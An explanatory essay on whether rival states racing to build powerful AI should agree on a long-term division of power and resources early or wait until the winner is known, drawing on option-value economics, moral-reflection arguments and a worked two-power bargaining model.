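# When to settle long-term governance during a race to develop powerful technology

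## What is the choice between settling now and settling later?

Rivals sometimes compete to develop a technology so powerful that whoever gets it first could dominate the rest. They can agree during the competition on how to divide power and resources afterwards, or they can wait until they know who has won.

Suppose two states of similar strength are racing to build the technology. Each thinks it has about an even chance of getting there first and expects the loser to end up with very little. A diplomat from one state proposes that they agree now to split the gains equally, whoever wins, and not to interfere in each other's territory. Her government's advisers disagree. Some object that nobody can yet tell what the gains will consist of, or what either country will want to do with them in thirty years, so the treaty would divide something neither side understands. Others reply that both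 governments have a reason to sign today, because either could lose, and that the winner will have no such reason once it has won.

### Why AI is the main case

The diplomat's problem could arise with any technology of this kind, and older work on it comes from bargaining theory, constitutional design and arms control. Most recent writing concerns artificial intelligence, because AI might quickly turn a small lead into a very large one. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI that can substitute for human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that decades of technical progress happen in a few years or less.

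Some politicians already talk as if the winner of the AI race would take everything. Greminger (2026), in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, quotes Donald Trump telling reporters in July 2026, "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period." The balance between the rivals also depends on factors other than AI models, such as space launch capacity. In Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026), a podcast episode of 10 November, the researchers Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity, and why this could shape a bargain with China even without a space race. The 99% figure is a projection that depends on SpaceX's Starship rocket entering service.

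### The terms

A *race* is a competition in which each side speeds up development because it fears a rival will get there first. A government that would rather go slowly may still hurry if it thinks its rival won't wait. Ferguson (2026), in a working paper for the Hoover Institution, counts two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. A settlement could therefore include companies, though the simplest case has two states.

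A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. A country could gain one without fighting anyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to Russia, which grew from a modest tsardom in the mid-1500s to an empire fifty times larger by 1900, partly through better military technology. Russia still draws strength from that land. They think the same could happen in space on a far larger scale. The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so a country that built industry off the planet first could dwarf the others without taking anything they already have.

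*Contain and verify the endgame of US-China AI competition*, by a former researcher on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, argues that being first to a powerful AI system is not enough for a good outcome. If that is right, the side that comes second keeps some bargaining power, and the diplomat's proposal becomes less urgent.

The *no-deal outcome* is what happens if the parties never reach an agreement. Usually, the winner of the race then decides alone. The winner might be generous, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that once superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) exists, the winner will no longer have an incentive to share power, and the loser will have no way to force it to.

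A *long-term settlement* is an agreement meant to fix, for decades or longer, who holds power and resources and the rules for changing this. Moorhouse (2026), in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, imagines the United States and China agreeing on a fixed division of future resources and installing automated systems to monitor and enforce it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI roughly as capable as people across all kinds of tasks.) The earlier paper with MacAskill describes a looser agreement that lets the race run to its end, with each country promising that if it wins, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A commentary from LawAI, a group that works on law and AI, considers having the two countries commit to giving each other their best models, since copying a model costs almost nothing. The commentary calls this a "naive" way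 to avoid a race, but it does directly address the source of the advantage.

The same question arises within a country. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no single person or tiny group should be able to seize the government. They expect that agreement to become harder to act on as it becomes clearer who could gain such power from AI.

*Lock-in* is a state in which institutions, values or a distribution of power have become very hard to change. *Here Are The Pathways*, an essay on how lock-in might come about, uses the word only for features of the world that stay stable for centuries or longer, and mostly applies it to bad ones. But good institutions can be locked in too, such as a decent constitution that nobody can amend.

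Lock-in and settlement are different things, and arguments about timing go wrong when they confuse the two. A treaty can collapse after ten years without locking anything in, and a winner who never signs one can entrench its rule more firmly than any treaty would have. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill lists several developments that could have such lasting effects, including AI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power and widespread space settlement. None of these requires the rivals to agree on anything. In his longer paper, *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he expects the variance in the value of the future, meaning the spread between how well and how badly things could still go, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking control. This is a personal estimate, and he is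 not very confident that the developments on his list will occur at all.

A *settlement window* is a period in which the parties whose consent matters are both able and willing to negotiate a long-term settlement. Early in a race, governments may not take the technology seriously enough to bargain over it, and late in the race, the leader may see no need to. Willing parties may still be unable to settle in time, because new treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that even superintelligence would dramatically speed this up in every case. An intelligence explosion might be over before negotiations had made much progress.

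### Safety rules and agreements on pace

Rivals can agree on many things without a long-term settlement, including safety rules for how each side builds and uses the technology. For example, a state can accept mandatory testing for dangerous capabilities before a system's release without conceding anything about who will own what in 2060.

Agreements on pace govern how fast the parties develop the technology. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) presents a detailed scenario of this kind by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his team. The United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions. Superintelligence then arrives only in 2040, after a cautious decade in which people work out how to make AI systems reliably do what they should, spread the technology's power widely and keep the whole process reversible.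 Such a deal gives the parties more time, and they can use some of it to work out final shares.

The separation isn't perfect. An agreement to slow down can preserve one side's lead or give the other time to catch up, so it changes each side's chances in the race even if it never mentions them. The leader may also have to make promises about what comes later to secure a slowdown. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a leading power could keep its lead by agreement, and use it to take the most dangerous period slowly, if it credibly committed to share power and benefits with the others afterwards. An agreement on pace would then depend on at least the outline of a long-term settlement. But many safety rules don't require such a settlement, and governments that cannot agree on how to divide the future have no reason to delay those rules.

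### Three options

An *early settlement* is a long-term settlement that the parties reach while the race is undecided. The diplomat's treaty is an example. The advantage of settling early is that both sides negotiate when either could still lose the race. The disadvantage is that they sign before they know much about what they are dividing, and perhaps before they have thought hard about what they want.

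*Deferral* leaves the long-term settlement until the race is over or its dangers have passed. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, Soares (2022) argues for ending the period of acute risk, and the time pressure that comes with it, before making any lasting decisions about the future, because he worries that early decisions would be rushed. Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, reaches a similar view for more political reasons. He thinks discussion of superintelligence policy will become viable and effective only after companies have deployed AGI, when far more people will care about the subject, and he worries that earlier effort would be wasted. Both hope that waiting will provide *option value*, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known.

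An *interim agreement* is a limited or temporary agreement that leaves the main questions open and provides for deciding them later. In *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention*, MacAskill (2026) proposes one way to do this. Technical benchmarks and a panel of experts would determine when an intelligence explosion had begun. The United States would commit in advance to pause frontier AI development for a month at that point and to convene an international convention. The proposal does not require anyone to decide now what the convention should conclude.

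Keeping a question open can require an agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a rule that nobody may send space-settling probes beyond the Solar System, at least for a time or without widespread approval, so that people can first deliberate about how to govern settlement. Without such a rule, the first country to launch could decide much of this for everyone. But a short arrangement may last longer than planned. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* describes how brief periods of entrenchment can grow into longer ones, and expresses the hope that brief periods of reflection can too.

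Two governments that sign nothing are also making a choice, because they accept the no-deal outcome if no later chance to negotiate arises. Suppose the diplomat's government puts the chance of real negotiations after the race at 25%, whoever wins. If it turns her proposal down and arranges nothing else, it accepts a 75% chance that the winner decides alone. Since it is as likely to lose as to win, it accepts a 37.5% chance that its rival wins and decides alone. If it thinks later negotiations are 90% likely, the chance of its rival deciding alone drops to 5%, and waiting looks far more reasonable. Whether waiting is a sound plan therefore depends on how likely later negotiations are, which people who propose waiting rarely state.

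### Where the question comes from

The idea that people settle on fairer terms when they don't know their own future position is much older than the debate about AI. Moorhouse compares early deals with the "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment he takes from John Harsanyi (1955) and John Rawls (1971), in which people choose the arrangements of a society without knowing what place they will have in it. Rivals in a race are less ignorant than that, because they know who they are and have some idea of who is ahead.

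Nick Bostrom applied a similar idea to AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's summary of his pages on collaboration, gives the argument. If several projects are close to success and the first to succeed stands to gain a lot, all of them may sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. Collaboration would probably bring more safety, slower progress and more equal outcomes, and it should start early, while nobody knows who will benefit most from it. Bostrom also recognized that few people at that stage think the project is important enough to negotiate over.

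He suggested that, in the meantime, people promote a "common good principle", under which superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. The principle doesn't specify who gets what, so it falls well short of a long-term settlement. One participant in the reading group predicted that everyone would support it until somebody gained an advantage, and that whoever gained it would then be unlikely to share.

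Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), excerpted in the post *What is existential security*, proposes that humanity proceed in three phases. It should first reach existential security, a state in which the risk of destroying its long-term potential is low and stays low. It should then undertake a "Long Reflection" on what kind of future to aim for, and only after that try to achieve it. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* cites Ord's estimate that the second phase might take "centuries (or more)". On this view, lasting decisions should wait. The plan works only if whoever holds power at the end of the first phase allows the second to begin, and a race makes that hard to assume.

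MacAskill and Moorhouse addressed part of this problem in 2025, when they asked which challenges people can leave for a well-behaved superintelligence to help with. They thought some could wait, such as the search for new drugs, but that agreements to share power should come earlier, because people can make them only while nobody is sure who will hold that power.

In a March 2026 paper, Moorhouse grants that people who decide early forgo later reflection and understanding. But he argues, using a simple model of two powers racing for dominance, that the expected gains from sharing shrink as the likely winner becomes clearer. He tentatively favours enabling some early deals, with safeguards. He finds resource-sharing between major powers the most promising kind of deal, but thinks it would also be the hardest to bring about.

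## What speaks for putting the settlement off?

The advisers who want the diplomat to wait can borrow an argument that economists first made about land.

### Irreversible choices under ignorance

Suppose a government can either keep a forest or clear it for farming. It knows roughly what the farmland would earn but not what the forest is worth, because nobody has studied most of the species in it. If it clears the forest today and learns next year that one of the plants was valuable, it can't undo the decision, whereas if it waits, it can still clear the forest next year. A simple comparison of average returns therefore undervalues keeping the forest.

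Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed this idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry did so in the same year. Arrow and Fisher called the extra value "quasi-option value" because "option value" already had another meaning in their field, though many economists now use the shorter name. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

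The same reasoning applies to two states that must choose between two constitutions for the world after the race. Each constitution is equally likely to be the better one. The better one is worth 100 to them and the other 20, so if they choose now, they can expect 60. If they wait, they will learn which is better and choose it, but the delay lowers its value by 10, which leaves them with 90. Waiting is better by 30, provided the choice stays open.

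Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a general formula. In simplified notation it is:

option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

A and B are the uncertain values of the two choices, and E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is what the states get on average if they learn before choosing, 100 in the example. The second is what they get on average if they choose before learning, 60 in the example. The option value is the difference, 40, and the states should wait if they would lose less than that by waiting.

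Option value can't be negative, because people who learn something new can always ignore it and choose as they would have without it. It also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so a government that cares only about average results can still gain by waiting.

But Fisher stresses that a delay has value only if the decision-maker learns something from it and can still act on what they learn. If the two states wait, lose the 10, and get advice that is right only 60% of the time, they average 58, which is slightly worse than choosing at once. The advice must be right more than 62.5% of the time to justify the delay. By waiting, the states would probably learn a lot about some matters, such as how much industry they can build in space or how well AI systems can monitor a treaty, but they might learn much less about how people who disagree deeply should share power.

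The argument also weakens if the states can correct an early mistake. Suppose they choose a constitution now, discover whether they were right before any harm is done, and can switch with a loss of 10 if they were wrong. They get 100 half the time and 90 half the time, an average of 95, which beats waiting. Waiting is better only if switching would lose them more than 20. A long-term settlement may well be that hard to correct, since whoever benefits from the mistake has a reason to block any change.

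Arrow, Fisher and Henry considered an all-or-nothing choice. Later economists found that the case for delay holds in fewer cases when people can commit partially. Two states could commit partially by dividing some resources now and leaving the rest for later.

Option value can be large or small in practice. In a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica described by the OECD, option value justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. Researchers who surveyed only 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa estimated that the lost chance to learn for another year made up more than 75% of average willingness to pay. Neither study is much evidence about the size of the effect for a treaty between great powers, but together they give reason to doubt that waiting always matters a great deal.

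Waiting can also do irreversible harm. In the OECD's example of climate policy, a government that delays action avoids spending money it can't recover, but it can't reverse the warming that happens in the meantime. The two states have a similar problem. They may be stuck with the wrong terms if they sign now, but if they wait, one of them may pull so far ahead that it no longer needs the other's consent. Option value is a reason to compare these two dangers, but it doesn't show that being stuck with the wrong terms is always worse.

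### Time for moral reflection

The government with the forest knows what it wants and lacks only facts, but people can also be mistaken about what they should want. In *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future*, Soares asks readers to imagine that the Romans had locked in their morals 2,000 years ago. Most people today would find that a tragedy, and he thinks later generations would feel the same if we locked in ours.

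If he is right, a settlement could be fair to both rivals and still be a disaster. The United States and China might divide space equally and then each fill its half according to moral views that their descendants would find appalling. Better bargaining wouldn't solve this, because neither government would be asking for anything better.

Soares wants to leave the question of how to shape the future to some healthy process that allows for moral growth. He doesn't specify the process, but he rejects an immediate, binding vote of all humanity on every aspect of the future as unrealistic. He thinks the danger from AI has to end first. He doubts that a competent worldwide collaboration will end it, so he expects that a small group will have to take some drastic step to stop anyone from destroying the world with AI. He thinks that group should then not impose its own values.

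It is hard to be confident that the group would refrain from deciding the future for everyone. Soares argues that anyone able to make such AI safe must have shown unusual competence and sanity, and that the serious researchers he knows of are all trying to avoid making that decision. His report is some evidence about researchers in 2022. But if states are racing, a government will probably control the winning system, and it may not share its researchers' scruples.

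One commenter on the essay calls planning for such a step dangerous and would rather have the major states reach an agreement before anyone deploys the technology. Another participant doubts there would be time, since AI might go from matching top scientists to far surpassing them in only one to five years. The commenter replies that states can conclude arms control agreements in less than five years. The disagreement matters because the commenter's route requires rivals to agree on something important during the race, whereas Soares's plan leaves almost everything to whoever acts first.

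Ord's long reflection, which might last centuries, would give people more time to think, but someone would have to protect it throughout. If nobody can stop a state from seizing resources in space or building a decisive weapon, the first state to lose patience will end the reflection for everyone. If there is a 1% chance each year that somebody breaks the arrangement, it has about a 90% chance of lasting ten years but only a 37% chance of lasting a century.

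A strong enough guardian could prevent this. But the guardian would then have power over every state on Earth for a very long time, and people who disagreed with the delay would have to obey. Some would object with good reason, for example because they were old or ill and the technology could save them. The guardian might also come to like its position and entrench its own power, which the plan was meant to stop anyone from doing.

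These objections are less serious if the reflection is short and the guardian has little to forbid. Soares prefers a short reflection if that is enough, and thinks it may take little calendar time if AI systems or uploaded human minds do much of the work. The guardian could leave people free to live and experiment as they like, and forbid only a few irreversible acts. But somebody still has to choose the guardian and list the forbidden acts. If the two rivals don't do this before the race ends, the winner will, so a reflection that both sides can trust may depend on an early agreement.

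Reflection might not produce an answer. In *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, Moorhouse observes that people rarely settle moral questions firmly enough to compel agreement, as they can with mathematical ones. He hopes that advanced AI could help by acting as an arbiter both sides trust. Without something like that, the rivals might reflect for fifty years and hold the same opposing views more firmly than before.

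Some moral views also count against leaving the future open. Another commenter on Soares's essay says that keeping the future free preserves the possibility of torture. Someone who thinks preventing extreme suffering matters more than anything else may therefore want to lock in at least a rule against torture immediately. I doubt most people would object to that rule, but the example shows that even supporters of reflection may not want to leave every question open.

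### Better advice later

AI might also help the two governments decide. In a February 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a group of AI strategy researchers proposed postponing most work on long-lasting deals about the future, such as how to divide galaxies and enforce the division. They would wait until humanity can do about a hundred times as much research on which decisions to make about AI and when. They roughly guess this will take five years, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 15.

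They argue that there are too few people to work on every question today. If AI systems will do a hundred times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, a researcher who spends this year on it adds very little. She would do better to study decisions that people must make sooner, such as how to adapt checks and balances as governments begin to use AI. The group would still develop concepts that help later thinking, build coalitions around some ideas, and do a brief first analysis of a postponed question in case AI help never comes.

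This advice is about research, and it supports postponing the settlement itself only if the researchers are right about when the deals will happen. They expect such deals to come naturally after the early period of the AI transition, when people can draw on much more advice from AI. If the rivals have to bargain during the early period, the research will arrive too late to help them, so the diplomat would need at least some of it now.

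In a comment on the proposal, Ord calculated how much the prospect of later help should change today's priorities. Suppose there is a 50% chance that more than a hundred times as much work gets done on a topic before anyone needs it, and a 50% chance of no appreciable extra work. Work today is worth less than 1% of its full value in the first case and keeps all of it in the second. On average, the prospect of later help only cuts the value of today's work roughly in half.

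Differences in importance between research topics can outweigh that reduction. A researcher should still choose the best question about long-term settlements if it would otherwise be more than twice as valuable as the best question about the next few years. If the chance of abundant later work is 90%, the value falls about tenfold, and fewer of these topics would be worth choosing. Ord concludes that a topic's timing is an important consideration but doesn't rule the topic out by itself.

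Ord also asks how to divide research effort across the whole field. Suppose each doubling of the total work on a topic brings the same amount of progress. The value of an extra hour is then inversely proportional to the hours already spent on the topic. A topic with a 50% chance of abundant later work should get half as much work in total as an equally important topic with no such prospect. At 90%, it should get a tenth as much. This would still leave much more work on long-term settlements than a quick first analysis. Ord admits that he simplifies by assuming later help will be either absent or overwhelming, and he isn't sure how best to relax that assumption.

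One of the researchers, whom Ord addresses as Owen, accepted the arithmetic but had two doubts. First, he thought that people working on a postponable topic should plan specifically for a world in which AI help doesn't come in time, instead of just discounting the value of their work. Such a world would probably be in worse shape, and he couldn't tell whether today's researchers would have more or less influence over it. Second, he thought these people might be able to make the help arrive sooner, which could be worth more than answering the question themselves.

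Owen also thought that a probability above 90% could be reasonable. He gave the example of people before the industrial revolution, who could have correctly predicted that humanity would have far more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone went to the Moon. Ord agreed with the first point but found it hard to go above 90% for most topics. AI might become good at engineering well before it becomes good at philosophy, outside researchers might not get access to the best tools, and people might need the analysis early because new ideas take time to spread.

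Ord's doubts seem especially strong for a settlement between rivals. The Moon landing didn't depend on how well anyone understood space strategy, and nobody lost bargaining power as that understanding improved. In an AI race, the systems that could give the best advice could also determine who wins. Each government may have to choose between negotiating with poor advice while the race is close and negotiating with excellent advice when it is nearly over. The side that is behind may also get worse advice.

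There is also no obvious point at which to stop waiting. The February proposal acknowledges that waiting longer will bring more and better thinking, even deep into an intelligence explosion. If the prospect of better advice is always reason enough to wait, the two governments will never sign. They need some idea of how good the advice has to be, or a date by which they will sign with whatever advice they have.

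### Bargains that the parties regret

Moorhouse worries that a state that signs early may later realise that its reasoning was poor at the time, however things turned out. Regret about the outcome alone is no argument against signing. If two rivals agree to split everything equally and one of them then wins the race, the winner may wish it had never signed, but the bargain was still reasonable, just as it is reasonable to insure a house that never burns down.

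He compares this with the limits that societies place on children, who can't take on debt or sign long-term employment contracts because adults suspect they don't fully appreciate what they would give up. Adults may have the same problem with resources in space. Someone might sell her claim to them cheaply because she can't imagine wanting much more than she has, and later think of many things she could have done with them, for herself or for others. If AI has taken over most paid work by then, she may have no way to earn back what she sold.

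Moorhouse gives the example of Russian privatisation in the 1990s. Every citizen got the same number of vouchers, which stood for a stake in the country's wealth. But most were trying to get by during hyperinflation and had little idea how share markets worked, so they soon sold their vouchers for very little. A small number of insiders ended up with much of the wealth. The equal division didn't last because some people understood much better than others what the vouchers were worth.

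Something similar could happen between states. A government with better AI forecasts might know that some obscure resource, perhaps a set of orbits close to the Sun, will matter enormously in twenty years. It could offer its rival generous terms on everything else in exchange for that resource. The rival might sign and discover its mistake too late to renegotiate. A smaller country that urgently needed money or protection would be even easier to exploit.

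How much this counts against an early settlement depends on its terms. The Russian sellers gave up an uncertain share for a fixed sum, so they lost out if the share proved valuable. The diplomat proposes that each side keep half of the gains, so each would still get half even if both had underestimated the total by a factor of a thousand. Her proposal is more exposed to other mistakes, such as a poor definition of what counts as a gain, or a rule that looks neutral but favours the country with more rockets. A treaty that allocated particular resources to each side would be closer to the Russian case.

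The danger of an unequal bargain remains if the parties wait, and it can grow. By the end of the race, the leader may have far better advice than its rival and far less need for a deal. The rival might understand exactly how bad the terms are and have to accept them anyway. Moorhouse is worried enough about unwise deals to want safeguards, but he is confident that allowing some early deals with the right ones would be much better than allowing none.

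Equal shares can't prevent one kind of regret. A government may sign on behalf of people who would have chosen differently, including people not yet born. If it bargains for as much territory as possible when its citizens would rather have guarantees of personal freedom, half of everything may be the wrong thing to ask for. More time could help, but only if citizens can use it to influence what their government wants.

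### Scarce attention and political timing

Even a government that knows what it wants has a limited number of experienced negotiators, and its leaders can fight only so many political battles at once. If they spend a summit arguing about who will own the asteroids, they may have no time left for a rule on testing dangerous AI systems. The testing rule would benefit both countries whoever wins the race, and it is much easier to explain to a legislature. A quarrel over the long-term settlement could even spoil safety talks that would otherwise have succeeded.

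This is a good reason to put urgent safety rules before the long-term settlement when the two compete. They don't always compete, though, since a promise to share can help secure a slowdown. Rivals who mainly fear an accident can agree on safety without such a promise, but those who mainly fear each other probably can't.

Leicht also favors waiting because he thinks most detailed work on superintelligence policy today will prove misdirected. Small technical and political details could lead to very different futures, and nobody yet knows which details will matter. He writes that people have already misinterpreted specific proposals, most of which turned out not to apply. Besides making politicians more willing to listen, deploying AGI should give researchers a better idea of what comes next.

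His argument assumes that superintelligence will arrive some years after AGI is deployed. He acknowledges that most of it doesn't apply if an intelligence explosion is rapid. In that case, a rival might win within months of politicians starting to take the subject seriously.

Leicht also sees that the years after AGI could be a terrible time to make policy. Many office workers might lose their jobs and demand radical measures. Countries without access to the best AI might fear that they would soon be defenceless, and strike while they still could. He points to Japan's war with Russia in 1904 and Germany's decision for war in 1914 as cases in which fear of a rival's coming advances fed escalation. Governments would also receive so many warnings at once that they might miss the most important ones.

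He therefore recommends preparing the political ground now. Governments could cushion the effects of AI on jobs, give more countries access to advanced systems, and hire people who understand the technology. These steps would make a later settlement easier to negotiate, and many would be worth taking even if there never was one. But they don't give either rival the main thing the diplomat is offering, which is an assurance about what will happen if it loses.

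Trump's remark about the winner of the race shows that the subject has also become easier to raise than Leicht's argument suggests. A leader who believes the race will be decisive may not want to share, especially if he expects to win. But he already thinks the stakes are high, so a diplomat wouldn't have to wait for AGI before raising the subject with him.

### The choice has to stay open

Most of the arguments for waiting assume that the two states will still be able to decide later. In the constitutions example, they get 90 from waiting only if nobody has imposed a constitution on them in the meantime. Soares's argument depends on whoever ends the danger from AI leaving the larger questions to others. Better advice is useful only to a government that still has something to negotiate with. Leicht's moment of political opportunity has to last long enough for a treaty.

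The worry about bad bargains is partly an exception, because a state offered bad enough terms may do better to refuse them and take its chances in the race, even if it never gets another offer. It is hard to argue this about the equal split offered to the diplomat. Her government has about an even chance of losing the race and would then end up with very little, so its advisers can reasonably tell her to wait only if they expect someone to be willing to negotiate later.

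## What is lost by waiting until the winner is known?

The diplomat's treaty is similar to an insurance policy. Before a fire, an owner and an insurer can both gain from a policy, because the owner would rather pay a small premium every year than risk losing everything. After a fire, the insurer would just be giving money away. In the treaty, each government gives up part of what it would get if it won, in return for something if it loses. Once the winner is known, the winning government would get nothing in return for what it gave up.

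### A forecast that hurts both sides

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* gives an example in which one of two people will have 100 units of resources and the other will have 25, and each is equally likely to be the one with 100. Each person's utility, a measure of how much they value what they have, is the square root of their units, so an extra unit matters less to someone who already has many. Without a deal, each person's utility will be either 10 or 5, an average of 7.5. If they agree to pool their resources and split them equally, each is certain to have 62.5 units and a utility of about 7.9.

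If a perfect forecast of the outcome appeared the day before they signed, whoever was about to get 100 units would refuse to pool them, and the deal would collapse. Both therefore have a reason to prevent the forecast, even though it is free. Without the deal, each has an expected utility of 7.5, which is worth the same to them as a certain 56.25 units, so each would give up as much as 6.25 units to have the deal without the forecast.

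*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) formalised this idea, which economists now call the Hirshleifer effect. *The value of information in efficient risk-sharing arrangements* (Schlee, 2001) proved that better information can make everyone worse off in a competitive market where people share risks. The proof requires the whole economy to behave as if one person owned all its wealth, which doesn't describe two rival states, but A and B can lose their deal even without a market.

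### The model of two powers

Moorhouse applies the same reasoning to the United States and China. If they make no deal, exactly one of them gains a decisive strategic advantage: the United States with probability p, or China with probability 1 − p. The winner ends up with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1.

He assumes that each side's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so going from 10 units to 100 is as good as going from 100 to 1,000, because both are tenfold increases. Winning has a utility of 4, since 10,000 is 10 to the fourth power, and losing has a utility of 0. Without a deal, the United States has an expected utility of 4p and China has an expected utility of 4(1 − p).

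A side's *certainty equivalent* is the guaranteed amount that it values as highly as a given gamble. For the United States, this is the amount whose logarithm is 4p:

certainty equivalent of the United States = 10^(4p)

certainty equivalent of China = 10^(4(1 − p))

At even odds, racing gives each side about 5,000 units on average, but each would accept any guaranteed amount above 100 units instead, because losing is so bad and the last few thousand units add so little. An equal split would give each side 5,000 units, fifty times that threshold.

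The *surplus* is what remains of the total after each side has received its certainty equivalent:

surplus = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p))

At p = 0.5, the two sides can gain 9,800 units from a deal, or 98.0% of the total. This falls to 60.2% at p = 0.9, 36.9% at 0.95 and 8.8% at 0.99.

The range of terms both sides would accept also narrows as one becomes more likely to win. At even odds, the United States and China could agree on any split from 1:99 to 99:1. Both would still accept an equal split as long as neither has more than about a 92.5% chance of winning. If the United States has a 99% chance, it would insist on at least 91% of everything, and China would accept as little as 0.01%.

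### Why the surplus tends to shrink

Moorhouse shows that neither side should expect the surplus to grow on average over time, though it would grow if the odds became more even.

His argument starts from the fact that today's p is the best estimate of tomorrow's. If both governments expected next year's evidence to favour the United States, they should already have raised their estimate. The evidence can still move p a long way, but the possible moves up and down must balance.

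Equal rises and falls in a country's chance of winning don't cancel out in their effect on the surplus. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning today and will have either a 70% or a 90% chance next year, with equal probability. If its chance rises to 90%, the least it will accept goes up by about 2,400 units. If its chance falls to 70%, the least it will accept goes down by only about 950. China's minimum changes by less than ten units either way. Waiting a year therefore lowers the expected surplus from about 8,409 units to about 7,685.

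The same thing happens whatever the starting odds, because the surplus is concave in p (its graph bends downwards everywhere). Its second derivative is −16(ln 10)² × (10^(4p) + 10^(4(1 − p))), which is always negative. The average surplus over a spread of values of p is therefore lower than the surplus at the mean of p, so waiting to learn anything about who will win lowers the expected surplus.

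### What the delay costs

If the two states settle late, they still divide 10,000 units, even though the surplus is smaller. But by then the favourite gains less from a deal and can demand more, so a government that plans to wait is gambling that it will be the favourite.

We can use Moorhouse's formulas to calculate the loss from that gamble, though he doesn't do so himself. Suppose the odds are even today, and the two states plan to settle once one of them reaches a given chance of winning. Each then gets its certainty equivalent plus half the surplus. If they settle when that chance is 90%, the favourite gets 6,989 units and its rival gets 3,011. Today, each state is equally likely to become the favourite or the rival. With logarithmic utility, an even chance of two amounts is worth the square root of their product, which here is about 4,587 units.

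| Favourite's chance when they settle | Surplus (% of total) | Favourite gets | Rival gets | Value of the plan to each side today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (settle now) | 98.0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 90% | 60.2 | 6,989 | 3,011 | 4,587 |
| 95% | 36.9 | 8,154 | 1,846 | 3,880 |
| 99% | 8.8 | 9,560 | 440 | 2,052 |
| Winner known, no deal | 0 | 10,000 | 1 | 100 |

If states wait until one side has a 90% chance of winning, each loses about 8% of what it could have had, and if they wait until the race is over, each loses 98%. Most of the loss comes near the end, so a government could wait through much of the race with only a modest loss if it could be sure of settling in time. That would be hard to guarantee, because a single breakthrough might raise a country's chance of winning from 60% to near certainty.

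These figures also assume that the favourite would split the surplus equally. If it could instead push its rival down to the least the rival would accept, a plan to settle at 90% would be worth only about 158 units to each side today. A state that expects a hard bargain later therefore has much more reason to settle early.

### Who holds out

Moorhouse finds that if the two sides always split the surplus in the same proportions, the weaker side wants to sign at once rather than stall and hope that its luck turns, while the favourite has a reason to wait.

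In the earlier example, the United States has an 80% chance of winning, which will become 70% or 90%. If the states sign today and split the surplus equally, the United States gets 5,789 units and China gets 4,211. If they wait a year, the United States gets either 5,308 or 6,989, a gamble it values as highly as a guaranteed 6,091. China gets either 4,692 or 3,011, which it values as highly as a guaranteed 3,759. The United States therefore prefers to wait.

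China can solve this by offering better terms. If it raises the American share to 6,150 and keeps 3,850, both do better than they would by waiting. Moorhouse appeals to the Coase theorem, the idea that parties who can bargain freely and without cost will find any deal that benefits them both. He concludes that a state should want to settle early even if it is well ahead, provided the other side offers it a large enough share.

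The gain from signing early may be small, however. In this example, the expected surplus falls by 724 units over the year, but the two states together gain only about 150 by signing now, because most of the lost surplus turns into a stronger position for whichever side is ahead. A gain of 1.5% might be too small to get the two states through a difficult negotiation, or to persuade a president who doesn't want voters to see him settle for less than victory. The payment also has to be something the favourite can count on, and China would need to trust the United States to keep its word after winning.

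### How much depends on fear of losing

The very large surplus comes from assuming logarithmic utility. A government with this utility function is so cautious that it would accept a guaranteed 100 units in place of an even chance of 10,000 or 1. Real governments may be less cautious.

If each side's utility is the square root of its resources, as in the example of A and B, Moorhouse's set-up gives a surplus of about 49% at even odds and 18% when one side has a 90% chance of winning. He doesn't report these figures, but they follow from the same steps. Both sides would accept an equal split only while neither had more than about a 70% chance of winning. A side with better odds than that would want more than half.

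If both parties are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average amount they get, settling early produces no surplus, because an even chance of everything is as good to them as a guaranteed half. The surplus can still be large if only one party is risk-averse. If China has logarithmic utility and the United States is risk-neutral, the surplus at even odds is again about 49%. But the United States would insist on at least half, so China would have to make any concession needed to reach a deal.

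In a separate example, Moorhouse shows how a bolder party can insure a more cautious one when the size of the total is uncertain. Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if the future is rich and 10 if it is poor, with equal probability. Annie is risk-neutral and Bob has logarithmic utility. Bob agrees to give Annie 30 units in the rich future, and she agrees to give him 8 in the poor one. Her average rises from 55 to 66, and his certainty equivalent rises from 31.6 to 35.5. Two states that disagree about how much risk to take could make a similar trade, but only before they learned how rich the future would be.

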